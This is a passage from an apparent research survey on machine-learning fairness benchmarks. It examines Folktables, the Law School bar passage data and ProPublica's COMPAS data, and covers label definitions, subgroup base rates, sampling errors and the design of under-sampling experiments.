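### Folktables

Ding and colleagues released Folktables to replace Adult. This software package builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year and which they must answer by law. The table lists the five tasks for 2018, with the accuracy of boosted trees and of always guessing the more common outcome.

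| What to predict | People included | Rows | Common answer | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 with an income above $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| In employment | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
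| Commute over 20 minutes | Workers over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Users can build each task for any of the 50 states or Puerto Rico and for any year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. They can also change the income threshold. The main advantage for studying small subgroups is the amount of data. A subgroup with 1% of the rows in the income task has about 16,600 members, eight times the number of Black women in Adult, so a researcher can under-sample it heavily in training and still test on thousands of people. The income task also has a single code for "husband/wife", which removes Adult's most obvious clue to gender.

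In the first results for the whole country, boosted trees without any remedy were 81.7% accurate and predicted high incomes for white people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. With the 2013 encoder, the only representation method compared, accuracy fell to 78.7% and the gap was still 16.6 points. Adjusting the output afterwards gave an accuracy of 79.2% and a gap of 0.3 points. The encoder had nearly closed the gap between women and men on Adult, but it did little here for the gap between Black and white people. Newer encoders may well do better.

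Results also varied by state. The encoder reduced the gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others, and a model that achieved parity in one state could lose it when tested in another. Results varied less over time. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their demographic parity gaps barely changed.

Ding and colleagues conjecture that no method will beat simple threshold adjustment on these datasets, because well-tuned tree models already come close to the lowest achievable error. If they are right, a fair representation cannot offer a better trade-off between accuracy and parity than threshold adjustment on such data, and its remaining advantage is that it hides the protected attribute from the user.

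More data did not reduce the racial gap in true positive rates. On the 1994 reconstruction, boosted trees correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners. On the 2018 data, with 32 times as many rows, they identified 66.5% and 51.7%, so the gap rose from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. These figures cannot isolate the effect of having more data, because the two datasets also differ in where $50,000 falls in the income distribution. After 24 years of inflation, it was much closer to the middle, with about 37% of the people in the 2018 data earning more, and the researchers' experiment showed that moving the threshold can change the gap.

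### What unfairness means when nobody decides anything

No bank, employer or court ever used Adult's income label to make a decision. Fabris and colleagues see little social use in predicting income from such data. The fairness scores therefore have no clear moral meaning, because whether an error hurts someone depends on how the prediction is used.

The hypothetical probe in the lender example mistakes high earners for low earners more often when they are Black women than when they are white men. If the lender uses its predictions to approve loans, it will wrongly deny high-earning Black women more often. If a hospital uses the same predictions to waive fees for low earners, those women receive a waiver they don't need, and the probe instead harms low earners whom it mistakes for high earners. The Adult data don't determine which of these errors matters more.

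Demographic parity is even harder to interpret. In the complete rows of Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, so a perfect predictor, like the perfect probe in the lender's example, would have a gap of 20 points. A lender might have good reason to approve men and women at equal rates, but Adult contains no loans, and a probe that predicted high income at equal rates for men and women would be wrong about many people's incomes.

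The scores have technical value even if no one acts on the predictions. If a probe detects a smaller share of the high earners among Black women than among white men, the representation may have kept less useful information about Black women. Ding and colleagues make a similar distinction for their own datasets, which they offer for comparing methods and not for studying inequality itself.

### Why researchers still use Adult

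Adult has several strengths as a benchmark. Trained, paid interviewers collected the data, respondents reported their own race and sex, and the Census Bureau designed the original sample to represent the population. The file is small enough for researchers to train an encoder on it hundreds of times, which they must do when they vary the allocation, method and random seed together. By 2021 more than 300 papers on fairness had used Adult, so researchers can compare a new method with many earlier ones.

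The Adult dataset is large enough for audits to find some problems that they would miss in smaller datasets. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), an audit of an ordinary model on Adult covered about 221 subgroups and found about 61 statistically significant fairness violations. On German Credit, which has 1,000 rows, the same kind of audit covered 31 subgroups and found an average of 0.3 violations.

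Results on the Adult data are less comparable across papers than they seem, because papers often use different versions of the dataset. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* trains on only 4,522 rows. *LiLAW* (2025), which tests a way of weighting training examples, uses 70% of the data for training and validation instead of the usual two thirds. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* lists 40,701 people, all Black or white. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) keeps all five racial categories and adds age groups. A difference of one or two points between papers may come from such choices, so a sound comparison requires one team to run every method on the same rows.

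Folktables seems to have supplemented Adult more than replaced it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) acknowledges the problems with Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, keeps them because they are the de facto benchmark, and adds three tasks from Folktables. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 still test on Adult, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* describes Adult and COMPAS as "two canonical fairness benchmarks". These examples don't show how common each choice is. Using both datasets makes sense for experiments on under-sampled subgroups, because Adult allows comparison with older methods and Folktables can show whether a result holds with a different threshold and a test set with thousands of Black women.

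## The Law School bar examination data

The Law School data describe students who entered US law schools in the fall of 1991, and the usual task is to predict whether each one passed the bar examination, the licensing test for lawyers. The data come from a study funded by the Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT admission test. Wightman (1998) explains in *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* that the council funded the study because of rumors that few students of color passed. The rumors had led applicants to wonder whether a legal education was worth the time and money, and nobody had reliable national figures to check them.

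### The students in the study

The study included 163 of the 172 accredited law schools on the US mainland. About 40,000 students entered in 1991, of whom 29,234 returned the first questionnaire and 27,478 agreed to release their records. By the end of the study, 24,814 of these had graduated, and Wightman had bar results for 23,103. The records include LSAT scores, undergraduate and law school grades, race, gender, family background and the results of up to five rounds of the bar exam.

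Fourteen states declined to supply results, so Wightman also used information from law schools and published lists of people who had passed. These lists leave out people who failed, but they were the only source of results for just 967 students.

Overall, 88.6% of examinees passed on the first attempt and 94.8% passed eventually. The first-attempt and eventual pass rates were 91.9% and 96.7% for white examinees, and 61.4% and 77.6% for Black examinees. The rumors of low pass rates were therefore exaggerated, but the racial gap was large, especially on the first attempt.

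### One study, several datasets

Researchers have made several datasets from this study, with different labels and numbers of people. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* uses one of the largest, with 27,479 records. The paper describes the task as law school admission in its main text, but gives the label as passing the bar in its supplement.

The base rate in that version is 80%, lower than either of Wightman's pass rates. The file most likely counts everyone without a recorded pass as a failure, since the 21,901 people who eventually passed are 80% of 27,479. If so, only about 1,200 of the roughly 5,600 "failures" are known to have failed. Another 2,700 had not graduated, and 1,700 had graduated but had no bar result on record, though some of these graduates probably passed.

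This would also widen the racial gap from 19 points among people who took the exam to 26 points. About 82% of entering law students were white and 6.8% were Black, which implies base rates of roughly 83% for white students and 57% for Black students.

Le Quy and colleagues describe a version with 20,798 records, about 89% of them with a positive label. The documentation for a statistical model of these data, *lawschool Bayesian Network*, defines the label as passing on the first try. It also reduces race to white and non-white, as does *Fair Classification via Transformer Neural Networks* (2022), where 16% of the students are non-white. The pass rate of this merged group is a poor guide to the results of Black students. In Wightman's figures, 72% of non-white examinees passed at the first attempt, including 81% of Asian Americans and 61% of Black examinees.

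Other versions of the data use grades as the outcome instead of bar exam results. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) studies the first-year grades of 21,791 students, and the fairness toolkit AIF360 also loads first-year grades as the outcome. These grades are numeric, so there is no base rate until a researcher chooses a cut-off. The label in OpenML's *Law School Admissions (Binarized)* is whether a student's undergraduate grade average, earned before law school, was above 3.

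Because the labels were so unbalanced, Kearns and colleagues randomly cut the data to 2,053 records, about half with each label. Balancing the labels changes a subgroup's base rate, unlike thinning the subgroup at random. Suppose a researcher kept all 1,200 people in Wightman's tables who never passed and a random 1,200 of those who did. Black students would make up 15% of the sample instead of 6%, because they are a quarter of the people who never passed. Their base rate would fall from 78% to 16%, and that of white students from 97% to 61%. Sampling alone would widen the gap from 19 points to about 45.

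The table shows how accurate a model would be if it always predicted the more common label.

| Records | Label | Accuracy of the constant prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 27,479 | Passed the bar, probably counting missing results as failures | 80% |
| 23,103 | Passed eventually | 95% |
| 23,103 | Passed at the first attempt | 89% |
| 20,798 | Passed at the first attempt | 89% |
| 2,053 | Passed the bar, after balancing | 51% |

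An accuracy of 88% would be a strong result on the first version, but on the second it would be worse than predicting a pass for everyone. Accuracy figures from different papers on "Law School" are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same version.

### The four subgroups

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* compares white men, white women, Black men and Black women, but does not give the size of each group. The closest available figures are in Wightman's report, which gives the number and percentage who passed the bar examination on their first attempt. The group sizes can be calculated from these figures.

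| Subgroup | Examinees | Share of the data | Failed | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 11,090 | 48.0% | 864 | 92.2% |
| White women | 8,192 | 35.5% | 693 | 91.5% |
| Black men | 524 | 2.3% | 211 | 59.7% |
| Black women | 843 | 3.7% | 316 | 62.5% |
| Everyone else | 2,433 | 10.5% | 541 | 77.8% |

In the Law School data, Black men are the smallest of the four subgroups and have the lowest base rate, whereas in Adult both are true of Black women. A study that under-samples only Black women in both datasets therefore tests a different situation in each.

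The false positive rate is the hardest to measure because it depends only on people who failed, and the small subgroups contain few of them. If a researcher sets aside 30% of these rows for testing, the test data will include about 63 Black men who failed, so misclassifying one of them changes the group's false positive rate by 1.6 percentage points. If the label is eventual passage, only 306 Black examinees of either gender count as failures. About 92 of them would be in the test data, perhaps 35 of them men.

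Under-sampling also reduces the number of failures in the training data. The other 70% of the rows would contain about 148 Black men who failed at the first attempt. Removing three quarters of the Black men would leave an encoder with about 37 of these failures.

### Race matters here, and gender barely does

Kokhlikyan and colleagues used mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent, to measure how informative race and gender are about the label. In Law School, where the label is passing the bar, the figure was 0.023 for race and 0.001 for gender. In Adult, where the label is income, it was 0.010 for race and 0.044 for gender. The datasets therefore complement each other, since race is the more informative attribute in Law School and gender is in Adult.

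A small gap between men and women on Law School is weak evidence that a method works. 89.4% of men and 87.5% of women passed the bar exam at the first attempt, so even a perfectly accurate probe would have a demographic parity gap of only 2 points by gender, compared with about 31 points between white and Black examinees. Its mean gap over the six pairs of subgroups would be 21 points, almost all of it due to race.

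The other columns are also weak predictors of gender. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, a linear model given the other columns and the label predicted gender with 58% accuracy, while guessing "man" for everyone would be right about 56% of the time. The model predicted race with 94% accuracy, but if the test included only white and Black students, guessing "white" for everyone would be right about 92% of the time.

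That result understates how well the data predict race. In Wightman's tables, 88% of Black examinees and 41% of white examinees had LSAT scores below the average for the entering class. This fact alone distinguishes the two groups with an AUC of 0.73. LSAT scores and law school grades are also the strongest predictors of passing the bar in Wightman's analysis. An encoder that hides race must therefore remove some of the information in the LSAT score, which is likely to worsen predictions of bar results.

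### What the scores, grades and results mean

The chance of passing the bar at a given LSAT score differs between racial groups. Among examinees with scores at or above the average, 95% of white people and 88% of Black people passed on the first attempt. Average scores within this range were similar across racial groups, so score differences are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. A model that learned the relationship between LSAT scores and passing mostly from white students would overestimate Black students' chances.

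There are several possible reasons. Clydesdale's *A Forked River Runs Through Law School* (2004), an analysis of the same study, concludes that law schools widen the academic differences students arrive with, and that differences in preparation or effort cannot fully explain this. The bar exam might also be unfair. Wightman did not investigate this because the database has no information about the exams' content. Her report does cite critics who argued that examiners had never defined the skills they were testing, as well as research defending the exam. If the exam is biased, the label is too, and equal error rates would not reveal it.

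Each state sets its own passing standard, so a pass also means different things in different places. On the first attempt, 93% of examinees passed in the Midwest and 83% in the Midsouth, Wightman's name for the region from Delaware to Tennessee. About 17% of Black examinees and 11% of white examinees took their first exam in the Midsouth, compared with 3% and 5% in the Midwest. Part of the racial gap in pass rates may therefore reflect where people took the exam, but the gap is much too large for these regional differences to explain most of it.

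Law school grades are difficult to compare too. Wightman standardized them within each school, so that an average student scored zero everywhere. But across six groups of similar schools, the average LSAT score ranged from about 29 in the lowest-scoring group to 42 in the highest. Wightman therefore adjusted the grades for students' LSAT scores and undergraduate records. Researchers who use standardized grades as a label need to check whether their version includes a similar adjustment, because without one, an average student at a highly selective school looks no stronger than an average student at any other.

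The data are also old. The LSAT scores are on a 10-to-48 scale that the test stopped using in 1991, so a current applicant's score must be converted before it can be used in a model trained on them. *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015) reports that nobody had since done a comparable national study of individual students. *It's Not Where You Start, It's How You Finish* (Taylor, Scott and Jackson, 2021) covers almost 5,000 people who graduated in 2018 and 2019, but from only 20 schools.

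### Law schools had already chosen these students

The data include only people whom a law school had admitted, so they cannot show whom a school rejected or how those applicants would have done. Several papers nevertheless present the data as a test of fair admissions. *Privilege Scores* (2025), for example, describes its 22,407 records as data on acceptance rates and gives the example of an applicant named Bell, whom a law school rejects because a model gives her too low a chance of completing her studies.

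Selection can also distort what a model learns about the people who remain. Suppose a school scores applicants from 0 to 10 on a test and an interview, and admits those whose two scores total at least 12. Someone who scores 4 on the test needs at least 8 on the interview. If good interviews also predict success and the dataset records only test scores, a model will learn that people who score 4 on the test do fairly well. It will then overestimate how well rejected applicants with the same test score would do, because they all had weaker interviews.

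The size of this distortion may differ by race, because law schools in 1991 used affirmative action. *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* compares only white and Black students, because it was unclear from the data how much preference schools had given other groups. Black students' share of the sample also fell from 6.8% at entry to 5.9% among those with bar results, mainly because they left law school at a higher rate.

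Even if selection caused no distortion, the data would contain few people whom a school would reject based on their predicted chance of passing the bar. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) uses the data in a test of admissions and fits a logistic regression to predict eventual passage. About 97% of white students had a predicted chance of passing above roughly 90%. Admissions officers have to judge many applicants who are weaker than these students.

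Researchers can still use the data to compare methods. Two encoders trained on the same rows are affected by the same selection, so if one keeps more of the information needed to predict bar results for Black students, the difference between them on this task is real. It is little evidence of which encoder would treat applicants more fairly. A higher true positive rate for Black women means that the probe recognizes more of those who went to law school and passed, but the rate excludes women who could have passed and were never admitted. Studying admissions would require records of all applicants and the schools' decisions, and a way to estimate how the rejected applicants would have done.

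## The COMPAS recidivism data

The COMPAS data cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and the usual task is to predict whether police arrested each defendant again within two years. Journalists at ProPublica compiled the data to check a commercial risk score, also called COMPAS, for racial bias. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias* that the score was biased against Black people, and ProPublica published the data.

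### How ProPublica built the data

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the journalists chose Broward because it is a large county that used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of everyone it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, up to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Jail and prison records showed when each person was behind bars.

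Several filters reduced the number of people.

| Who remains | People |
|---|---|
| Everyone the county scored in 2013 and 2014 | 18,610 |
| Defendants awaiting trial | 11,757 |
| Those with usable case records, minus 756 people left out for unclear reasons | 10,331 |
| Those with two years of follow-up, or with a new arrest within two years | 7,214 |
| Those with a clear score and a matching charge within 30 days of it | 6,172 |

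The 30-day rule is meant to ensure that the charge in the file is the one that led to the score. Researchers use both of the last two files. ProPublica also made a smaller file for violent crime, where the base rate after the same filters is 16%, so researchers need to state which file they used.

The label is positive if a person committed a new offense that led to a jail booking within two years. ProPublica did not count traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court hearing, or later charges for crimes committed before the person was scored. It chose two years because, according to the score's guide, the score predicts a new misdemeanor or felony over that period. A second column in the file of 7,214 people also counts arrests after the two years, which raises the number of positives from 3,251 to 3,471 and the base rate from 45% to 48%.

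### The score and the dataset

The COMPAS score comes from software made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software rates their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The COMPAS dataset is ProPublica's file of defendants, which has more than 50 columns, including the score.

Some researchers use the dataset to audit the COMPAS score, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does in a case study of the score's fairness. To test representations, researchers instead train an encoder on columns such as age, charge and number of prior offenses, and then train a probe to predict new arrests. Findings about the score may not hold for such a probe. ProPublica found that the score's false positive rates for Black and white defendants differed by 21 percentage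 points. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* combined many models newly trained on the same dataset and found a gap between groups of only 1.8 to 3 points.

The dataset also doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the score. According to Fabris and colleagues, Northpointe pointed out that it lacks several inputs, including a scale for drug problems and the age at which a court first found the person guilty. If researchers include the score in the encoder's inputs, the representation may carry over the score's errors, and the test will no longer evaluate the encoder alone.

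### The four subgroups

The counts below come from Responsibly's *Demo*, part of the documentation for a fairness toolkit, and refer to the file of 6,172 people.

| Subgroup | People | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2,626 | 42.5% |
| White men | 1,621 | 26.3% |
| Black women | 549 | 8.9% |
| White women | 482 | 7.8% |
| Everyone else | 894 | 14.5% |

ProPublica reported base rates by race but not by race and gender together. In the file of 7,214, the base rate is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. These figures mostly describe men, who make up 83% of the Black defendants and 77% of the white ones. If the base rate for Black men were 15 points higher than for Black women, for example, the rates would be about 54% for the men and 39% for the women. A study of the four subgroups should therefore report all four base rates.

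Black defendants outnumber white defendants by three to two in the COMPAS data. White women are the smallest of the four subgroups, whereas the smallest is Black women in Adult and Black men in Law School. A method that gives more weight to small subgroups would therefore give the most weight to white women on COMPAS and the least to Black men. If a probe wrongly flags Black men more often than others, a shortage of Black men in the training data is unlikely to be the reason.

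Removing Black defendants from the training data creates a shortage that the original data do not have. This can be useful for testing whether a method that worked with many Black defendants still works with few.

A test set of 30% of the file includes only about 145 white women. If they are rearrested at the same rate as white defendants overall, about 88 will have no new arrest, and each of those 88 who is wrongly flagged will raise the group's false positive rate by 1.1 percentage points. This estimate is still more stable than the true positive rate for Black women in Adult, which depends on about 42 people, because the COMPAS labels are more evenly balanced.

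### The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe

ProPublica treated medium and high scores as predictions that the person would reoffend and compared them with the arrest records. The table is based on ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated medium or high | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| New arrest | 1,901 | 966 |
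| Of these, rated low | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Rated medium or high | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, no new arrest | 805 (37%) | 349 (41%) |
| Rated low | 1,522 | 1,600 |
| Of these, new arrest | 532 (35%) | 461 (29%) |

ProPublica emphasized that among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. ProPublica also fitted a model that controlled for prior crimes, later recidivism, age and gender, and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

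Northpointe replied with a report by William Dieterich and two co-authors. In Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company says it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its case rests on percentages like those in the bottom half of the table, which group defendants by score instead of by outcome. Among people with medium or high scores, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so these ratings were, if anything, slightly more often correct for Black defendants. Northpointe also argued that the score was about equally accurate for both races. ProPublica's own figures support this. Given two defendants of the same race, the score ranked their risk correctly 62.3% of the time for Black pairs and 62.5% for white pairs.

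Both sides used the same data, and the same 805 people appear in both halves of the table. ProPublica divided that number by the number of Black defendants with no new arrest, and Northpointe divided it by the number of Black defendants with medium or high scores. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, as they do here, no realistic score can satisfy both sides. The dispute is about which error matters more. ProPublica's measure is the risk that a defendant who will not be arrested again gets a medium or high score, while Northpointe's measure helps a judge decide how much to trust such a score.

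The equalized odds gap is the kind of measure ProPublica used on COMPAS. The COMPAS score itself has an equalized odds gap of 0.41, the sum of a 20-point difference in true positive rates and a 21-point difference in false positive rates. Its demographic parity gap is 24 points, while a perfect predictor of the labels would have a gap of 12 points.

The score's errors also differ by gender. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) finds that the score errs mostly by overestimating women's risk and underestimating men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. The public argument was almost entirely about race, so it did not settle how the score treated Black women.

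### An error in the two-year sample

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica selected people for the two-year file. The criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so only people scored by April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed people with later scores if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. This left 998 extra people in the file, all labeled as recidivists.

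Removing them lowers the base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The table shows what happens to the other figures for the COMPAS score.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
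| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 people had much the same scores as the other people with new arrests. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's figures change more. Among people with medium or high scores, the share who had no new arrest rises from 39% to 48% overall. Northpointe had used the same file without noticing the mistake.

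The correction also makes the score look less useful. Its accuracy is about 65% on the original file and 66% on the corrected one. But always predicting "no new arrest" would be right 55% of the time on the original file and 64% on the corrected one. The score's advantage therefore falls from ten points to two, though a different cut-off might do better. Likewise, a probe that is 66% accurate clearly improves on this baseline with the original file but barely does with the corrected one.

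The error can also leak the label to a model. In the original file, everyone with a score from after April 1, 2014 has a positive label, so an encoder that receives the date can learn to associate late dates with recidivism. Columns about the new offense, such as its charge and jail date, leak the label even more directly because they are filled in only for people with a new offense. The filters that reduce the file to 6,172 people do not fix the sampling error, and the base rate in the filtered data is still 45.5%. Fabris and colleagues warn that results are hard to reproduce and compare because there is no standard way to prepare the data beyond ProPublica's.

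### Arrests as a stand-in for offenses

The label records arrests, not offenses, so uneven policing can distort both the base rates and the measured errors. For example, suppose that 10% of the white defendants with no new arrest had committed offenses that went undetected, that their scores were distributed like those of the other white reoffenders, and that police had missed no Black reoffenders. The base rate for white defendants would rise from 39% to 45%, halving the difference between the races. The false positive rate for white defendants would fall from 23% to 20%, so the gap that ProPublica found would grow from 21 points to about 25. These assumptions are invented and cannot be tested with the arrest records.

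Switching to ProPublica's violent-crime file does not solve the problem of biased arrests, and it leaves far fewer positive labels. Some researchers have suggested using only violent crime, on the assumption that arrests for it are less biased. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Riccardo Fogliato and others, who found that the chance of an arrest for a violent crime still varies with features of the offense, including race. Surveys that ask people about their own offenses can add information that arrest records lack, but the COMPAS data include no such answers.

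Prior offenses, which are among the main predictors, also come from police and court records, so the inputs have the same weakness as the label. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalls that three arrests on a white man's record were a sign of serious trouble, but three on a Black man's record meant little because police there constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. An encoder that treats people with the same number of prior arrests alike may therefore miss differences in their conduct, even if it never receives the race column.

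### Missing records and merged races

The records also contain misspelled names and wrong birth dates, which sometimes led ProPublica to match a score with another person's criminal record. ProPublica checked 400 random cases and found an error rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 points. At that rate, about 230 of the 6,172 people would have the wrong history or label. Many people's records lack an offense date or a jail date.

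A more serious omission is that the data do not clearly show who was in jail before trial. People in jail have little opportunity to commit a new offense, so researchers can observe how defendants behave when free only among those the courts released. If judges detained Black and white defendants at different rates, the released defendants may not be comparable. ProPublica tried to exclude time in jail or prison from the two-year follow-up, but this does not show how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

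The race column uses the sheriff's office's categories, which had no option for Pacific Islanders and treated "Hispanic" as a race, although US official statistics treat it as an ethnicity that people of any race can have. Bao and colleagues also cite evidence from criminal justice data that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they classed as Black. If that is true in Broward, some people in the white subgroups may belong in other subgroups.

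Researchers tend to merge or drop small racial groups before an experiment starts. Of the 6,172 defendants in the file, only 31 are Asian and 11 are Native American, and *Beyond Incompatibility* merges them into "Other". Studies that compare only Black and white defendants leave out 894 people, including 509 Hispanic defendants, who outnumber the white women. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used ProPublica's data to compare the score's accuracy and outcomes for Hispanic and other defendants. Its author suspected that tools developed mainly on white people might work less well for minorities.

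### Should researchers still use these data?

Bao and colleagues argue, partly on statistical grounds, that researchers should stop using COMPAS as a general test for new fairness methods. A benchmark needs correct answers to score methods against, but in these data the label, the race column, the inputs and the selection of people may all be biased. A method could therefore improve its score without predicting offenses any more fairly.

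They also argue that correct data would not be enough, because judges decide who goes to jail and can ignore an algorithm's advice. Some studies suggest that judges depart from it more often for Black defendants. Each jurisdiction also decides how to respond to each risk level. One study of such tools found that the predicted chance of a new arrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42%. The same scores could thus lead to very different detention rates in two counties, and an equalized odds gap does not measure any of these effects.

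The choice of task also involves value judgments. Predicting new arrests to decide whom to detain prioritizes preventing crime through detention over aims such as rehabilitation, and assumes that courts should use such tools. Bao and colleagues think researchers often adopt these positions without noticing, because they copy the experiment from an earlier paper. Some papers treat a high-risk prediction as the desirable outcome because the dataset codes it as positive. For general tests of a method, Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations instead.

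The best defense of using the COMPAS data is that some questions require them. *Beyond Incompatibility* acknowledges the criticism but uses COMPAS because it builds on an argument that Kleinberg and colleagues developed around the COMPAS case. Using the same data lets readers compare the two directly. Audits of the COMPAS score have an even stronger justification, because ProPublica collected the data for that purpose. Bao and colleagues largely allow for such work, since they criticize papers that use the data merely to promote a method. Fabris and colleagues credit the dataset with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, though they advise against using it to build tools for courts.

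This reply offers less support to a test of representations, because such a test uses the data to compare methods. Label bias may not affect every encoder equally, so it could change their ranking. Suppose one encoder preserves traces of heavy policing in a person's arrest history and another removes them. The first may predict new arrests better even if both predict new offenses equally well, so the second would score worse for removing something that a fair method should remove. Under-sampling experiments on COMPAS can still show how well an encoder preserves information about arrests when a subgroup becomes scarce, but showing that the encoder would treat defendants more justly requires evidence from outside these data.

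## What under-sampling does, and what reweighting repairs

Each of the three datasets has a different scarce subgroup, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of scarcity have to create it. They remove people from the training data until the subgroups reach a chosen ratio, then measure how much worse the model performs on the subgroup they made scarce. They can also test whether giving that subgroup's remaining members more weight in training compensates for the people removed. Most of this work used ordinary classifiers without a separate encoder, and much of it dates from before 2025.

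### Imposing a ratio of 10:2:2:1

A controlled experiment could fix the training total, leave the test data untouched, and sample white men, white women, Black men and Black women for training in a ratio of 10:2:2:1. (Wang and colleagues also use four subgroups to test their encoder, InfoCORE.) The table compares this ratio with each dataset's own shares, excluding people who are neither Black nor white.

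| Subgroup | 10:2:2:1 | Adult | Law School | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 67% | 63% | 54% | 31% |
| White women | 13% | 28% | 40% | 9% |
| Black men | 13% | 5% | 3% | 50% |
| Black women | 7% | 5% | 4% | 10% |

The same ratio changes each dataset differently. On Adult, it halves the share of white women but doubles the share of Black people, from 10% to 20%. Black women make up a larger share of Adult at this ratio than in the full dataset, so it would be wrong to call them under-sampled there. On Law School, the ratio multiplies Black men's share by five. COMPAS is the only dataset where it reduces Black people's share, by cutting Black men from half of the data to 13%.

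The ratio also limits the size of the training set, because a researcher can only remove people, not add them. The next table assumes that two thirds of Adult and 70% of the other datasets are available for training.

| | Adult | Law School | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white people available | 28,800 | 14,500 | 3,700 |
| Subgroup that runs out first | Black men | Black men | White men |
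| Largest training set at 10:2:2:1 | 10,700 | 2,750 | 1,700 |
| Black women available | 1,390 | 590 | 384 |
| Black women in that training set | 715 | 183 | 113 |

In the Adult data, Black women's share of the sample rises, but their number falls by half, to 715, of whom only about 43 would be high earners. Whether this counts as under-sampling depends on whether a model's performance for a group tracks the group's share or its number.

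A result at 10:2:2:1 should therefore be compared with a result at another ratio and the same total size. An equal split allows a total of at most about 5,600 rows on Adult, 1,500 on Law School and 1,350 on COMPAS, because every subgroup must supply a quarter of the rows. At that total on Adult, the encoder would be trained on 1,390 Black women in the equal split and 370 at 10:2:2:1.

Changing the subgroups' shares also changes the overall base rate. On Law School, the pass rate in the training data falls from 90% to 86% at this ratio, because Black students fail more often in these data. A model may then predict fewer passes for everyone because of the lower base rate rather than because of scarcity.

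*FairSplit* (2026) describes a test that changed the training data but kept each method's old settings. It used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with one group cut to 5% of the training data. The demographic parity gap was 54 points for an untreated model and 52 points for adversarial debiasing, which penalizes a model if a second model can recover the group. The paper's own method reduced the gap to 18 points. Tuning may explain part of this difference, because the old settings may suit some methods better than others on the new data.

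### When a group's share is zero

Many researchers remove some groups completely before an experiment begins. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 69 papers that used COMPAS, whose race column has six categories. They could work out how race was treated in 59 of them. Researchers discarded some groups in 38 of these papers, merged groups in 20, and kept all six in one. Asian and Native American defendants were separate groups in only that one paper, and 53 of the 59 were left with just two groups.

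Discarding a group is the extreme case of under-sampling, but unlike a controlled experiment, it also removes the group from the test data, so the test can't show how the model would treat its members. Merging groups keeps these people in the test data, but the average can hide their results, as with Adult's merged non-white groups.

The 69 papers were published in 2021 or earlier. Simson and colleagues also checked papers from 2023 and found much the same practices, except that researchers had quickly adopted Folktables.

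The way a dataset is prepared can change which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues studied nine papers that had prepared the Bank Marketing dataset, a record of whether a Portuguese bank's customers accepted a telephone offer, in seven different ways. They trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, and by equalized odds, a measure of fairness. Between pairs of versions, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.75 for F1 score but only 0.04 for equalized odds, so the fairness ranking on one version predicted almost nothing about the ranking on another. Close agreement on fairness was unlikely from the start, because some versions protected different attributes, such as age or marital status.

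### How error depends on the number of examples

In their 2021 experiments, Rolf and colleagues modeled a group's error as the sum of three terms:

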